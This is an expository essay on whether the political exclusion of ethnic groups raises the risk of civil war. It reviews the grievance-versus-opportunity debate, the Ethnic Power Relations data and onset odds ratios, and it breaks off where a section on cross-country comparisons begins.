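# Political Exclusion of Ethnic Groups and the Onset of Civil War

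## What political exclusion is, and why it might lead to civil war

Ethnic groups with no share in their country's central government rebel more often than groups that have one. In most years, though, most excluded groups do not rebel, and researchers have argued for decades over how much exclusion contributes to the rebellions that do occur.

The Albanians of Kosovo are one such group. They were the large majority in a province of Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia. In 1989 the Serbian leadership under Slobodan Milošević took away most of the province's self-rule. The authorities then dismissed tens of thousands of Albanians from state jobs, and Albanians had nobody of real influence in the cabinet, the ministries or the army command in Belgrade. For most of a decade they responded with boycotts and ran their own unofficial schools and clinics, under a leader, Ibrahim Rugova, who rejected violence.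 A small armed group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, began attacking police in the mid-1990s. In 1997 the government of neighbouring Albania lost control of the country, looters emptied the army's depots, and cheap rifles came over the border. Early in 1998 Serbian police killed dozens of villagers, including women and children, in the Drenica region. Many Albanians then joined the Kosovo Liberation Army, and within months Kosovo was at war.

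By then the exclusion had lasted almost nine years. The fighting can be explained as the response of a people whom Belgrade had shut out, or as the work of a small armed group that got its chance when guns became cheap. The data on political exclusion came out of a debate over these two kinds of explanation.

### The terms

An ethnic group is politically excluded when it has no representatives with real influence in the central executive (the presidency, the cabinet, the senior administration and the army command). A group with only a token minister is still excluded, as is one that runs its own province but has no influence in the central executive. Excluded groups can have the vote, and some are rich. The Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) data, in which country experts record each group's access to executive power since 1946, follow this definition.

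*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025), a study of 15 wars since the end of the Cold War, uses "ethnic group" broadly to mean linguistic, racial, religious and regional groups whose members share a culture and believe in a common ancestry. EPR covers only politically relevant groups, meaning those that some organisation claims to represent in national politics or that the state discriminates against politically.

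A civil war is a fight between a government and an organised rebel force inside one state, but researchers disagree about how many deaths are needed for a conflict to count. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin 2003) uses a threshold of at least 1,000 deaths in total, averaging at least 100 a year, with at least 100 on each side to exclude one-sided massacres. *Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler 2004) uses a threshold of 1,000 combat deaths a year, with each side suffering at least 5% of them. Much of the later work includes any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The onset is the first year of the conflict.

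We say as shorthand that a group "rebels" when a rebel organisation claims to fight on the group's behalf and some of the group's members fight in it. The organisation may be tiny, and most of the group may reject it.

The debate is about grievance and opportunity. A grievance is a group's shared judgement that it is being treated unjustly and that the state is to blame. Opportunity is whatever makes rebellion feasible, such as a weak state, recruits, money, rough terrain or outside help.

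### Yearly risk and odds ratios

Fearon and Laitin counted 127 civil wars starting in 6,610 country-years (one country observed for one year). That is 1.92 starts per 100 country-years. This is the base rate, the yearly risk for a country when nothing else is known about it. A factor that doubled or tripled the risk would therefore raise it from roughly 2% a year to roughly 4% or 6%.

Suppose that 1,000 ethnic groups share power and 1,000 are excluded, and that in one year war begins for 10 of the groups that share power and 30 of the excluded ones. The yearly risks are then 1% and 3%. The excluded groups are three times as likely to fight, but their risk is two percentage points higher, and 970 of them have a peaceful year. Both the relative and the absolute comparison are correct, but either one alone would mislead readers.

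Most studies report an odds ratio rather than either of these figures, because logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces one. The odds are the number of cases with a war divided by the number without, which is 10/990 for the groups that share power and 30/970 for the excluded groups. Dividing the larger odds by the smaller gives an odds ratio of 3.06, close to the risk ratio of 3. The two ratios are close only when the event is rare. If the risks were 50% and 75%, the odds ratio would be 3, although the second risk is only 1.5 times the first.

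Small yearly risks also add up. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to a little under 10% over ten years, and 3% a year comes to about 26%.

### The case against grievance

In 1970 the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr argued that people turn to violence when they have less than they believe they are due, a gap he called relative deprivation. David Snyder and Charles Tilly objected two years later that every society contains many frustrated people, so frustration does not predict where violence will break out. The evidence did not settle the dispute. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch 2011) recounts that by the end of the 1980s, some studies had found that inequality raises the risk of conflict, others that it lowers the risk, others that it raises or lowers it depending on the level of inequality, and others that it has no effect.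 In the 1990s Gurr studied ethnic minorities and found that their grievances contributed to violence indirectly, through mobilisation.

Then came two studies with much better data, and both went against him.

Fearon and Laitin studied the 161 countries that had at least half a million people in 1990. They used data from 1945 to 1999 to find which traits raised the odds that a civil war would start in a given year. Poorer countries were at greater risk. With everything else at its median, a country at the tenth percentile of income had an 18% chance of civil war over a decade, compared with 11% at the median and 1% at the ninetieth percentile. Mountains, a large population, recent independence, political instability and oil exports also raised the risk. The median country had a 10% chance of war over a decade, which rose to 21% if it exported oil.

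Ethnic diversity did not predict civil war once Fearon and Laitin compared countries at similar incomes. The standard measure of diversity is the fractionalisation index, the probability that two people picked at random from a country belong to different ethnic groups. Civil war is more common in diverse countries, but these countries also tend to be poor, and after accounting for income the estimated effect of diversity was less than half the size of its standard error. A quite diverse country at the eightieth percentile of income had about a 5% chance of war in the next five years, compared with 15% for a quite homogeneous country at the twentieth percentile. The result for diversity did not change when they instead used the size of the largest group, the number of languages, or a marker for countries where an ethnic majority faces a sizeable minority, or when they looked only at wars fought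 along ethnic lines.

Their measures of grievance predicted civil war no better. Among countries with similar incomes, democracies had as many civil wars as dictatorships. Countries that denied recognition to minority languages or discriminated against minority religions had no more civil wars than others. The same appeared true of countries with unequal incomes, though the data on inequality were poor.

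Fearon and Laitin's explanation is that most of these wars were insurgencies, fought by small, lightly armed bands from rural bases. The active rebels often number in the hundreds or low thousands, and a government could destroy them fairly easily if it knew who and where they were, so the outcome depends on whether it can find them. Poor states struggle to do this because they have bad roads, corrupt officers, and police who know little about the villages. Their soldiers also often retaliate against civilians, which drives more people to the rebels. Fearon and Laitin accept that grievances may well motivate those who fight, but argue that grievances are too common to distinguish the countries and years in which war begins.

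Collier and Hoeffler, economists at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They reasoned that rebellion, like murder, needs both motive and opportunity, and asked which is rare enough to explain rebellion. Their data cover 79 wars between 1960 and 1999, divided into five-year periods. They measured opportunity by exports of raw materials (which rebels can loot or tax), the share of boys in secondary school (boys with better prospects cost more to recruit), economic growth, terrain, and money from emigrants. They measured grievance by ethnic and religious diversity, polarisation, lack of democracy, and inequality of income and land.

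The opportunity measures predicted civil war best. In the model, a country with no raw-material exports had a 1% risk of war over five years, against about 22% for a country where such exports made up a third of national income. Raising the share of boys in secondary school by ten percentage points cut the risk from 11.5% to 8.6%. Diversity, if anything, lowered the risk. The most diverse societies had a quarter of the risk of homogeneous ones, perhaps because a rebel army drawn from many groups has trouble holding together.

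These results are less solid than they look. The model estimates an 11.5% risk of war per five years for a country that is average in every respect, but wars began in about 7% of the episodes, so its percentages are better for comparing countries than for predicting wars. Because of gaps in the economic data, the main regression covers only 46 of the 79 wars, and Fearon and Laitin, writing about an earlier version, noted that such gaps cluster in poor and war-torn countries. A formal test could not reject either the opportunity model or the grievance model in favour of the other. The two teams also disagree about what opportunity consists of. Fearon and Laitin found no effect of raw-material exports, and they read low income as a sign of a weak state. Collier and Hoeffler read it mainly as a supply of cheap recruits, but concede that poverty might equally be a grievance.

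### What a diversity index leaves out

One measure of grievance remained in Collier and Hoeffler's final model. This was ethnic dominance, which they defined as the largest group making up between 45% and 90% of the population. It nearly doubled the risk of war, but the statistical support is thin. The result misses the usual 5% threshold and weakens when the cut-offs change, and Fearon and Laitin found no such effect for a similar measure. Collier and Hoeffler included ethnic dominance because they reasoned that where people vote by ethnicity and one group has a majority, a minority may fear that it will never hold power. The idea of exclusion was therefore already present in one of the two studies that did most to discredit grievance as a cause of civil war. But Collier and Hoeffler had no data on who was actually excluded, so they inferred it from population shares.

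Population shares are a poor guide to that. The fractionalisation index is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each group:

F = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Two countries that are each 60% one ethnic group and 40% another have the same fractionalization index, F = 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48, even if they distribute power differently. In one, the two groups may divide the cabinet and the army command between them, while in the other the larger group fills every post, or the smaller one does, as white South Africans did under apartheid. If excluding a group from the state leads to war and diversity alone does not, a regression on F can't distinguish the two countries and may well show no effect.

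In a *World Politics* article (excerpted on the political-science site Good Authority), Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min criticized earlier studies for either leaving out the state or assuming it was ethnically neutral. They argued that particular ethnic groups capture the state to different degrees, and traced about half of the conflicts since the Second World War to ethnic struggles over state power. That share does not measure the risk of conflict, which would also require counting the excluded groups that did not rebel. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch 2014) makes a similar criticism of the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, because it compares individuals without considering which group they belong to. Rebels mostly fight in the name of groups, so the inequality that matters should be inequality between groups, which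 the economist Frances Stewart calls horizontal inequality.

I think the reply succeeds against the diversity result, but it does not answer all the contrary evidence. Fearon and Laitin also looked at discrimination against languages and religions, which is closer to exclusion than any measure of diversity, and found no link to civil war there either. The defence has to be that a group can easily have its language recognised without having a seat in the cabinet, or the reverse. That is true, but it narrows the claim to exclusion from executive power.

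The colonial wars offer some support for a link between exclusion and civil war, since colonial subjects are among the clearest cases of people without a share in the state. Fearon and Laitin left 13 of these wars out of their main models, partly because the data for whole empires are so rough. Adding them roughly triples the estimated effect of diversity, though it remains statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fearon and Laitin argue that the imperial powers suddenly weakened after 1945, while oppression in the colonies did not suddenly worsen. This is a persuasive explanation of when the wars began, but it does much less to explain why the colonised were the ones fighting.

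Another objection is that grievances are too common to explain something as rare as civil war. Exclusion is also common, but it varies between groups and can change from year to year, so researchers can test whether war is more likely when a group is excluded. Laitin later made the objection stronger, arguing that the explanation is whatever turns a latent grievance into violence. This is partly a disagreement about the word "explanation". A condition found in many peaceful places can still triple the risk of war where it is present, as in the invented example above, and that would matter to someone deciding whom to admit to a cabinet.

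### From exclusion to war, link by link

*Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug 2013) gives the fullest account of how exclusion could lead to war, describing a causal chain of seven links.

For exclusion to lead to civil war, people first have to see themselves as members of the group and think that membership matters in politics, which is truer in some countries and decades than in others. Members then compare their group's position with that of other groups, especially those in office. Social psychologists have found that competition for scarce things such as power, wealth and prestige readily turns groups against each other.

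A low position becomes a grievance only when members of the group judge it unjust. Many benefits depend on a share in government, including public jobs and services, a fair trial, protection from arbitrary violence, and the standing of belonging to a people who "own" the state. On this account, anger at going without these is sharpest after downgrading, a recent loss of power, because people miss something they had thought was theirs. The fourth link is blame. Members must hold the state responsible, rather than bad luck or their own leaders. Politicians do much to persuade them of this. Some compete to make the most extreme claims, and turn a demand for a few posts into a matter of the group's survival.

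Those four links all concern motive, but the fifth, mobilisation, also requires means. Discontent turns into petitions, strikes, boycotts and marches only if somebody organises them and people have some money and ways to reach each other.

The sixth link is the government's response. The government can offer posts, reforms or autonomy, and a group that gets a real concession, or believes one is coming, has little reason to risk a war. It can also refuse, or respond with force. Repression of the whole group, not just activists, is especially dangerous because staying quiet no longer keeps anyone safe. The last link, from a refused demand to war, depends mostly on whether the rebels have weapons, recruits, places to hide and perhaps a friendly neighbouring country, and whether the state is too weak to crush them early. All the factors on Fearon and Laitin's list matter at this stage.

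Kosovo fits the scheme fairly well. By the early 1990s its Albanians had the motive and an organised movement, and the government refused their demands. But they lacked the means to fight until 1997. The killings of early 1998 then made it much harder to argue for patience.

Cederman and colleagues describe the path from exclusion to war as probabilistic, since exclusion need not produce grievance and mobilisation need not end in war. They also hold that each step can be treated as necessary, so that war does not follow if any step is missing. This partly explains how exclusion can matter even though most excluded groups stay at peace, because a long series of uncertain steps will often fail at some point. If each of seven steps had an independent 50% chance of happening, for example, fewer than one excluded group in a hundred would reach war, though the real chances are surely neither equal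 nor independent.

Fearon and Laitin would dispute that the early links are necessary. On their account, a rebel band needs local people not to inform on it, but does not need them to share its grievances. A few hundred armed men who know everyone in the district can keep people from informing by threatening them. If Fearon and Laitin are right, war can start even when the first four links hold for very few people besides the rebels themselves. Testing this would require evidence of what people in the group were saying and doing before the fighting began.

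Statistical studies cannot directly test whether grievances link political exclusion to civil war. *From Horizontal Inequality to Civil War via Grievances* (2013), the book chapter that sets out this explanation, notes that grievances are hard to measure across a large number of cases. It instead identifies conditions likely to produce them, such as inequality between groups, and checks whether war follows. This approach assumes that grievances connect those conditions to war. If excluded groups rebel more often, that fits the explanation, but the same pattern would appear if rulers excluded groups they already expected to rebel.

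## Comparing ethnic groups: how often the excluded rebel

Testing whether excluded groups rebel more often than others requires data that also cover groups in government. For years the standard dataset was Minorities at Risk (MAR), which Gurr and his colleagues collected to follow minorities that faced discrimination or had mobilised politically. Unlike diversity indices, MAR recorded how states treated particular groups, but it left out majorities and nearly all groups in power. Researchers could therefore compare badly treated minorities with somewhat better treated ones, but had hardly any governing groups to compare them with.

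Studies based on MAR reached conflicting results, which *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min 2010) lists. Some found that political disadvantage made rebellion more likely, while others found that the degree of exclusion had no effect on secessionism. Gurr's own study of the 1980s associated discrimination with less rebellion. Cederman and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the sample. They add that a list of minorities is poorly suited to countries where a minority rules, or where the same group could be persecuted in one period and govern in the next, as in Chad, Afghanistan and Liberia.

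### How EPR records who holds power

Cederman, Wimmer and Min built EPR to fill the gap. They covered the 155 countries that in 2005 had at least a million people and 5,000 square kilometres of land, and asked nearly a hundred specialists in ethnic politics to code them. Contacting and consulting the specialists took almost two years. The team then settled the codings in workshops, where it checked the specialists' answers against other sources and its own decisions on similar countries.

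The experts decided which groups were politically relevant. A single organisation speaking for a group is enough for it to qualify. Bad schools or prejudiced employers do not count as political discrimination. In some countries and periods no group qualifies, because national politics is not organised around ethnicity. Since groups gain and lose relevance, the experts divided 1946 to 2005 into periods and coded each one separately. The resulting list has 733 groups.

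They then judged how much executive power each group's leaders had. They looked at the posts that mattered most in the country at the time, such as the army command in a military dictatorship, and recorded major shifts rather than every cabinet reshuffle. They did not take the group's size into account, so a group with one important ministry counts as a junior partner in government whether it makes up half the population or a twentieth.

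The codings rank groups by their access to power, from a monopoly down to active discrimination. Some neighbouring categories differ only slightly. A group with one minister can be coded as a junior partner if an expert thinks the minister has real influence, or as powerless if the expert thinks the minister is a token. A group without power is coded as discriminated against, rather than powerless, if the state excludes it on purpose.

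Cederman and colleagues identified rebellions using a list of armed conflicts that researchers in Uppsala and Oslo maintain. The list includes fights between a government and a rebel organisation, or between factions of an army, with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. It excludes riots, pogroms and massacres of civilians. Cederman's team counted a conflict as ethnic only if the rebels declared ethnic aims and also recruited and formed alliances along ethnic lines. They then assigned it to the group in whose name the rebels fought. This gave 124 ethnic conflicts and 146 onsets, because in some conflicts more than one group rebelled. About half reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

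If a group's status changed in the year a war broke out, EPR records the status before the outbreak. A group whose ministers were dismissed from the cabinet after fighting began is therefore not counted as excluded before the war.

The team has kept extending the data. *Integrating Data on Ethnicity, Geography and Conflict* introduces the 2014 version, which runs to 2013, includes 819 groups, and links them to named rebel organisations.

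### 146 onsets in 29,519 group-years

The table gives the raw counts of Cederman and colleagues for each rung of the ladder.

| Status | What it means | Group-years | Onsets | Onsets per 100 group-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Holds all executive power | 1,672 | none, by definition | – |
| Dominant | Holds power alone, apart from token members of other groups | 1,709 | none, by definition | – |
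| Senior partner | Shares power and has the more important posts | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31 |
| Junior partner | Shares power and has the less important posts | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34 |
| Regional autonomy | Influences a regional government but not the central one | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24 |
| Powerless | Has no central or regional power, but faces no deliberate discrimination | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60 |
| Discriminated | The state deliberately keeps it out of central and regional power | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93 |
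| Separatist autonomy | Has declared its territory independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99 |
| All groups | | 29,519 | 146 | 0.49 |

(The published table has 0.46 in the last row, but 146 out of 29,519 is 0.49%.)

The article's main comparison is between all excluded groups (the bottom four statuses) and all included groups (the top four). War began in 0.66% of excluded group-years and 0.23% of included ones, a ratio of almost 3. This ratio overstates the difference because the included side contains 3,381 group-years of monopoly and dominance. In EPR, a group with either status cannot rebel because it is the government, so these years lower the included rate without adding any wars.

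It is fairer to compare the excluded groups with groups that share power and could have rebelled. These groups had 27 onsets in 8,241 group-years, or 0.33%. The raw onset rate for excluded groups is about twice as high.

A constant yearly risk of 0.66% comes to about 15% over 25 years, and 0.33% comes to about 8%. Even for groups under active discrimination, the 25-year risk is about 21%, so most excluded groups could expect to go a generation without a rebellion in their name. These figures probably overstate the share of groups that ever fight, because some groups fight repeatedly. There were 146 onsets among 733 groups, so at least 587 groups, or four in five, had none in the sixty years.

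### Two kinds of autonomy

EPR counts groups with regional autonomy as excluded, but they had the lowest rate of rebellion in the table, at 0.24%, no higher than that of partners in government.

In regressions that accounted for group size, income, past conflict and recent losses of power, Cederman and colleagues found that groups with regional autonomy had 2.3 times senior partners' odds of rebelling. With only 13 onsets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.6, so the data fit anything from a somewhat lower risk than that of senior partners to a much higher one. The estimate probably rises with these adjustments because autonomous groups tend to have other traits that keep the peace, such as being small or living in richer countries. The raw rates therefore don't show that regional autonomy is as safe as a share of national power, though it would also be wrong to treat autonomous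 groups as simply excluded.

The original version of EPR coded a group as having either regional autonomy or a share of central power, though some groups have both. The 2014 version records regional autonomy separately. To count as autonomous, a group must have real influence over a regional executive that does something substantial, such as running schools or raising taxes. The governments of Swiss cantons and Indian states qualify, as does the Kurdish government in northern Iraq, but the administrative regions of many central and eastern European countries do not. In about a fifth of the group-years with a share of central power, the group also has regional autonomy.

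This improves the data but makes studies harder to compare. A group with only regional power now counts as "powerless" at the national level. Merging regionally autonomous and powerless groups in the original table gives 58 onsets in 12,915 group-years, a rate of 0.45%, compared with 0.60% for powerless groups without autonomy. A study that uses the newer version and ignores the separate variable for autonomy will therefore tend to find a smaller effect of being powerless.

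Including groups with separatist autonomy, by contrast, raises the onset rate for the excluded. These groups account for 476 group-years, under 3% of the excluded total, but 16% of the onsets. They have declared their territory independent of the central government, so in many cases they have excluded themselves. Cederman and colleagues say that every one of them became involved in violence at some point, so the status looks more like a stage of a conflict than a cause of one. Without these groups, the excluded had 100 onsets in 17,421 group-years, or 0.57% a year, and their rate falls from twice that of partners in government to about 1.75 times. Cederman and colleagues report that removing the separatist cases did not change their other findings.

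### Comparing like with like

Raw rates don't isolate the effect of exclusion, because excluded groups also differ from partners in government in other ways. To separate these effects, Cederman and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 24,445 group-years, leaving out monopoly and dominant groups and years in which a war was already under way. The coefficient for exclusion is 1.2121. Coefficients in this kind of model are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so the odds ratio is e^1.2121 = 3.36. This means the estimated odds of war for an excluded group were 3.36 times those for a partner in government, holding the model's other variables constant.

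The model uses the logarithms of group size and income, so their effects depend on proportional changes. If a group's share of the population doubles, its odds of rebelling are multiplied by 2^0.2902, or about 1.22.

| Difference between two otherwise similar groups | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded rather than sharing power | 1.21 (0.27) | 3.4 |
| Lost power in the previous two years | 1.64 (0.39) | 5.2 |
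| Twice as large a share of the population | 0.29 (0.08) | 1.2 |
| One more past conflict | 0.85 (0.17) | 2.4 |
| Country has twice the income per head | −0.37 (0.10) | 0.8 |

Because onsets are so rare, we can read these odds ratios as risk ratios. An excluded group had slightly more than three times the risk of a group with the same size and history that was a partner in government in an equally rich country. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 5.7.

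The adjusted ratio of 3.4 is well above the raw ratio of 2. Partners in government are likely to be larger, on average, than excluded groups, and many live in poor countries where parties divide the cabinet by ethnicity. Their size and poverty would both raise their raw rate of rebellion, hiding part of the difference between them and excluded groups. The raw ratio is better for describing how often excluded groups fought, and the adjusted ratio is better for estimating what exclusion might contribute.

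The estimate held up when Cederman and colleagues changed the model. The odds ratio was 3.5 with controls for world regions, and 4.0 when they counted only the 76 conflicts that reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year. In the most demanding check, they used country fixed effects to compare groups and years only within the same country, and the odds ratio was 3.8. Mountains, colonial history and anything else that stays the same within a country cannot explain a difference found this way. However, this method discards every country that never had an ethnic conflict, so it cannot show why those countries stayed peaceful.

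Cederman and colleagues report an often-repeated result that excluded groups are about three times as likely to fight at every level of national income. But their model has no term that would let the ratio vary with income, so it would have produced a roughly constant ratio even if the true ratio varied. If the ratio really is constant, exclusion causes the most deaths in poor countries, because the risk of war is already higher there and tripling it adds more wars.

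Cederman and colleagues took each group's status as given, so none of these adjustments accounts for how groups come to be excluded. The estimate could be too high if rulers exclude the groups they think might rebel, or too low if they include them in government to placate them, as *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* explains.

### Recent losses, large groups and old wars

Downgrading has the largest odds ratio in the table. Cederman and colleagues counted a group as downgraded if its access to state power had fallen within the previous two years, and such a group's odds of war were about five times higher. In the model, this effect multiplies the effect of exclusion. If a partner in government with no recent loss has a yearly risk of 0.3%, the risk is about 1% for a similar group that has long been excluded and about 5% for one that was removed from government last year.

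This fits the idea that people resent losing power more than never having had it. It also fits the more practical explanation that a group recently in office still has officers, money and contacts that a long-excluded group has lost. The coefficient does not distinguish between these explanations. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2.4 to 11, and the uncertainty is greatest for large groups. Changing the window from two years to one, three, four or five made no real difference.

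Among partners in government, the evidence for an effect of downgrading comes from only two events. In Togo, President Eyadéma had long filled the army and administration with members of his own Kabré group. He had to accept power sharing in 1991, and later that year he and his army allies launched a coup. In Cameroon, power passed from the Fulani-dominated government of President Ahidjo to that of Paul Biya, a Beti, and a coup followed in 1984. In both cases, people who had recently run the state tried to retake it from inside rather than through a rural insurgency.

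A short window can miss the link between a group's loss of power and a later rebellion. In Kosovo, almost nine years passed between the loss of self-rule and the war, so even a five-year window would count the Albanians there as having no recent loss. Cederman and colleagues mention a similar case, the Sara of Chad, who dominated the country until 1978 and rebelled in 1991.

Among excluded groups, larger ones were more likely to rebel. The odds roughly doubled for a group ten times the size of another. A larger group has more recruits and money, and its leaders can argue that shutting out a third of the country is a greater scandal than shutting out a fiftieth. Size made no detectable difference for groups that shared power in government.

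The risk of rebellion may not keep rising with a group's size. In their 2011 study of inequality between groups, Cederman and colleagues used a model in which the risk could rise and then fall as an excluded group grew relative to the group in power. They estimated that the risk peaks when the excluded group makes up about 38% of the two groups' combined population. A tiny group cannot win, and a very large one may get concessions without fighting. The evidence for a decline beyond the peak falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

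The result for past conflict is the least robust. In the main model, each earlier war more than doubled the odds of another, but the effect nearly vanished in the comparison within countries, where the coefficient dropped from 0.85 to 0.11. Cederman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variation among the countries that remain in that comparison. Lasting problems in some countries may also have caused both the earlier and the later wars.

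Where a group lives also affects which kind of war it fights. Wucherpfennig, Weidmann and colleagues (2011), in *Politically Relevant Ethnic Groups across Space and Time*, mapped the settlement areas of the EPR groups. Groups far from the capital and close to a border were more likely to be involved in wars over territory. Location had no effect on wars over control of the government.

### Rich and poor groups

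Excluded groups are often poor, so poverty might explain their rebellions. Cederman and colleagues tested this in 2011. Few countries publish incomes by ethnic group, so they used a world map by the economist William Nordhaus, who had estimated economic output in 1990 for each cell of a grid, with cells one degree of latitude and longitude across. They laid each group's settlement area over the grid, added up the output inside it and divided by the number of people. This gives an income per head, g, which they compared with the average for all groups in the country, G:

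inequality = [ln(g/G)]²

Squaring the logarithm gives a group with half the average income the same score as one with twice the average. In Yugoslavia, the Slovenes and Croats rank far above the average and the Albanians of Kosovo near the bottom.

The study covered groups of at least half a million people from 1991 to 2005, a sample of 3,967 group-years with 42 conflict onsets at the 25-death threshold. Both rich and poor groups fought more than those near the average income. Inequality was measured as the squared log of the ratio between a group's income and the average, and its coefficient was 1.73. A group with half or twice the average income has an inequality value of (ln 2)² = 0.48, so its odds of conflict onset were e^(1.73 × 0.48), or 2.3 times those of a group at the average. For a group with a third or three times the average income, the odds were about 8 times as high.

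Exclusion still had an odds ratio of 3.2 after this adjustment, close to the 2010 result, so it does not seem to be a proxy for poverty. Exclusion and poverty each appear to raise the odds of rebellion separately. An excluded group with half the average income would have about seven times the odds of rebelling as a group with average income that shares power in government.

These figures for wealth are rough. When the researchers included smaller groups, or extended the sample back to 1946, the coefficient fell to about 0.66, and a group with half the average income had only 1.4 times the odds. They had good reason to leave out small groups, which the grid is too coarse to measure. The map also covers only one year, and for some countries, including Myanmar with its many long-running ethnic rebellions, the underlying figures are so poor that it shows almost no differences. Errors of this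 kind would normally make inequality look less important than it is. The finding for rich groups is less certain than the one for poor groups. The effect shows up in wars over territory rather than wars over the central government.

One of their checks gives weaker support for the link between exclusion and war. They took the status of 286 groups in 1992 and looked at which had an onset by 2005. Exclusion in 1992 still doubled the odds, but the result was no longer statistically significant. They suggest this is because groups moved in and out of power during those years, which a measure taken only in 1992 misses. That is plausible, given how strongly downgrading predicts war. It also means that knowing which groups are excluded today only weakly predicts which will rebel over the next decade or so.

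Rich groups may rebel because they believe they are paying for everyone else, as many Slovenes and Croats did. Oil does not seem to explain the effect for rich groups, which grew when the researchers took oil income out of the figures. But oil does seem to add to the risk for excluded groups. *Political Exclusion, Oil, and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, a study of settlement areas, found that excluded groups with oil in their territory were more likely to start fighting than those without it.

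### Discriminated against or merely powerless

An ethnic group can lack ministers because the state bars it from office, or because it is small and remote and has been overlooked. If grievance drives rebellion, groups that face deliberate discrimination should rebel more often than those that are merely powerless. The raw rates of rebellion are consistent with this, at 0.93% for discriminated groups and 0.60% for powerless ones. Cederman, Wimmer and Min found odds ratios of 5.3 and 3.3 relative to senior partners, both statistically significant. These two estimates differ by not much more than the standard error of either. *Political Exclusion and Civil War* (2014), a later book chapter, again found that the risk grows with a group's distance from power.

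Alcorta, Swedlund and Smits (2020), in *Discrimination and ethnic conflict*, argued that discrimination accounts for most of the link between exclusion and conflict. They paired 155 ethnic groups within 28 countries of sub-Saharan Africa and recorded which pairs had violence between them each year from 1990 to 2013. Conflict occurred in 375 of the 9,783 yearly observations of pairs. Between a group in power and an excluded group, the odds of conflict were 60% lower if the excluded group did not face discrimination. Before adjustment for other factors, pairs of a group in power and an excluded group that did not face discrimination were no more violent than other pairs.

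The contrast with the worldwide results comes partly from what the two teams counted. Alcorta and colleagues counted every year of a conflict, whereas Cederman, Wimmer and Min counted only the first. Alcorta and colleagues also included government attacks on civilians. If a state barred a group from office and then massacred its members, their data would list it as a discriminated group in conflict, even if nobody in the group had fought. Their study is good evidence that discrimination and violence go together, but weaker evidence that discrimination makes groups rebel.

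They also found that discriminated groups were less likely to be in conflict when they were much poorer than the group in power, and more likely when the two groups had more people in professional and managerial jobs. This seems to conflict with the worldwide finding that poor groups fight more, but that finding compares a group's wealth with the national average, while the African one compares it with that of the group in power. Still, the African result suggests that very poor groups may lack the means to rebel even when they have strong reasons to.

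### How far to trust the codings

EPR quantifies specialists' judgments, most of which were made in hindsight. An expert coding the 1960s in 2006 knew which groups had later rebelled. When it was unclear whether a minister had been influential or a token, the expert may have leaned towards "token" if the minister's group later took up arms.

If such decisions wrongly assigned 19 of the 119 onsets to excluded groups rather than partners in government, the true raw rates for the two categories would be equal. But all 19 errors would have to run in the same direction, and erasing the adjusted ratio would take more than 19. Errors unrelated to later wars would blur the categories and make exclusion look less dangerous than it is. The gap between discriminated groups and partners in government is also harder to attribute to such errors, because deliberate discrimination usually leaves evidence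 such as laws, purges or public statements.

The workshops, and the rule about coding a group's status before the outbreak, do not remove hindsight bias. The atlas published with the 2014 version helps more, because it gives the reasons and sources for the main coding decisions, so outsiders can challenge them. Hindsight is also less of a problem when experts code a year soon after it ends, since nobody yet knows which groups will rebel.

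Another problem is that EPR treats an ethnic group as a single actor. It codes a whole group as "included" if a few of its politicians are in the cabinet, however little support they have, and as rebelling if a few hundred of its members take up arms. Cederman, Wimmer and Min did not record how representative the leaders were, though they concede that parties and politicians, not ethnic groups, sit in governments. The effect is visible in their data, where ten of the 27 onsets among partners in government were attempts at secession, typically by radical splinter groups that rejected the deal other leaders had accepted. Examples include the United Liberation Front of Assam in India and the Albanian rebels in Macedonia.

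In cases like these, people who felt shut out were fighting in the name of a group that EPR counts as included. This makes power sharing look more dangerous, and the effect of exclusion smaller, than a finer measure might. *Integrating Data on Ethnicity, Geography and Conflict* defends using ethnic groups as units on the grounds that they usually hold together well enough over the span of a conflict. That is reasonable for a worldwide comparison, but it does not help predict which faction of a group will fight.

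The last difficulty is that EPR lists only politically relevant groups. *Socially relevant ethnic groups*, from a project to extend MAR to all sizeable ethnic groups, points out that this excludes groups that have not mobilised. If whatever leads a group to organise also makes it more likely to fight, the sample is biased.

Cederman, Wimmer and Min reply that politically relevant groups were at war in fewer than one in two hundred of the years they studied, so political relevance clearly does not mean the same thing as violence. This is true, but it is not evidence about the groups missing from their data. The extended MAR project allows a better test, because it lists 1,157 groups and its researchers have coded a representative sample of 74 that MAR had left out. *Integrating Data on Ethnicity, Geography and Conflict* reports reproducing the main results of 2010 with the new data. The project's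 own account, *Introducing the AMAR (All Minorities at Risk) Data*, is more cautious. It reports that preliminary correlations suggest the selection of groups may have distorted what researchers believe about ethnic conflict.

The missing groups probably rebelled rarely, and few of them can have had ministers, since nobody claims to speak for them in national politics. Adding them would therefore lower the rate of rebellion among groups without power. For example, if they added 9,000 group-years without a single war, the excluded rate would fall from 0.66% to 0.44%, and its raw ratio to the rate for partners in government would fall from 2 to about 1.35. These groups belong in the comparison if the question is how often people without power take up arms, but not if it is whether a ruler should admit an organised minority to the cabinet.

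## Comparing countries and periods

Studies of ethnic groups leave out countries where ethnicity plays no part in politics and wars that are not fought along ethnic lines. Researchers have to compare countries to learn whether governments that exclude more of their people have more civil wars overall. This also lets them test exclusion directly against the diversity index and the Gini coefficient, in the kind of regression that Fearon and Laitin used to argue against grievance as a cause of civil war.

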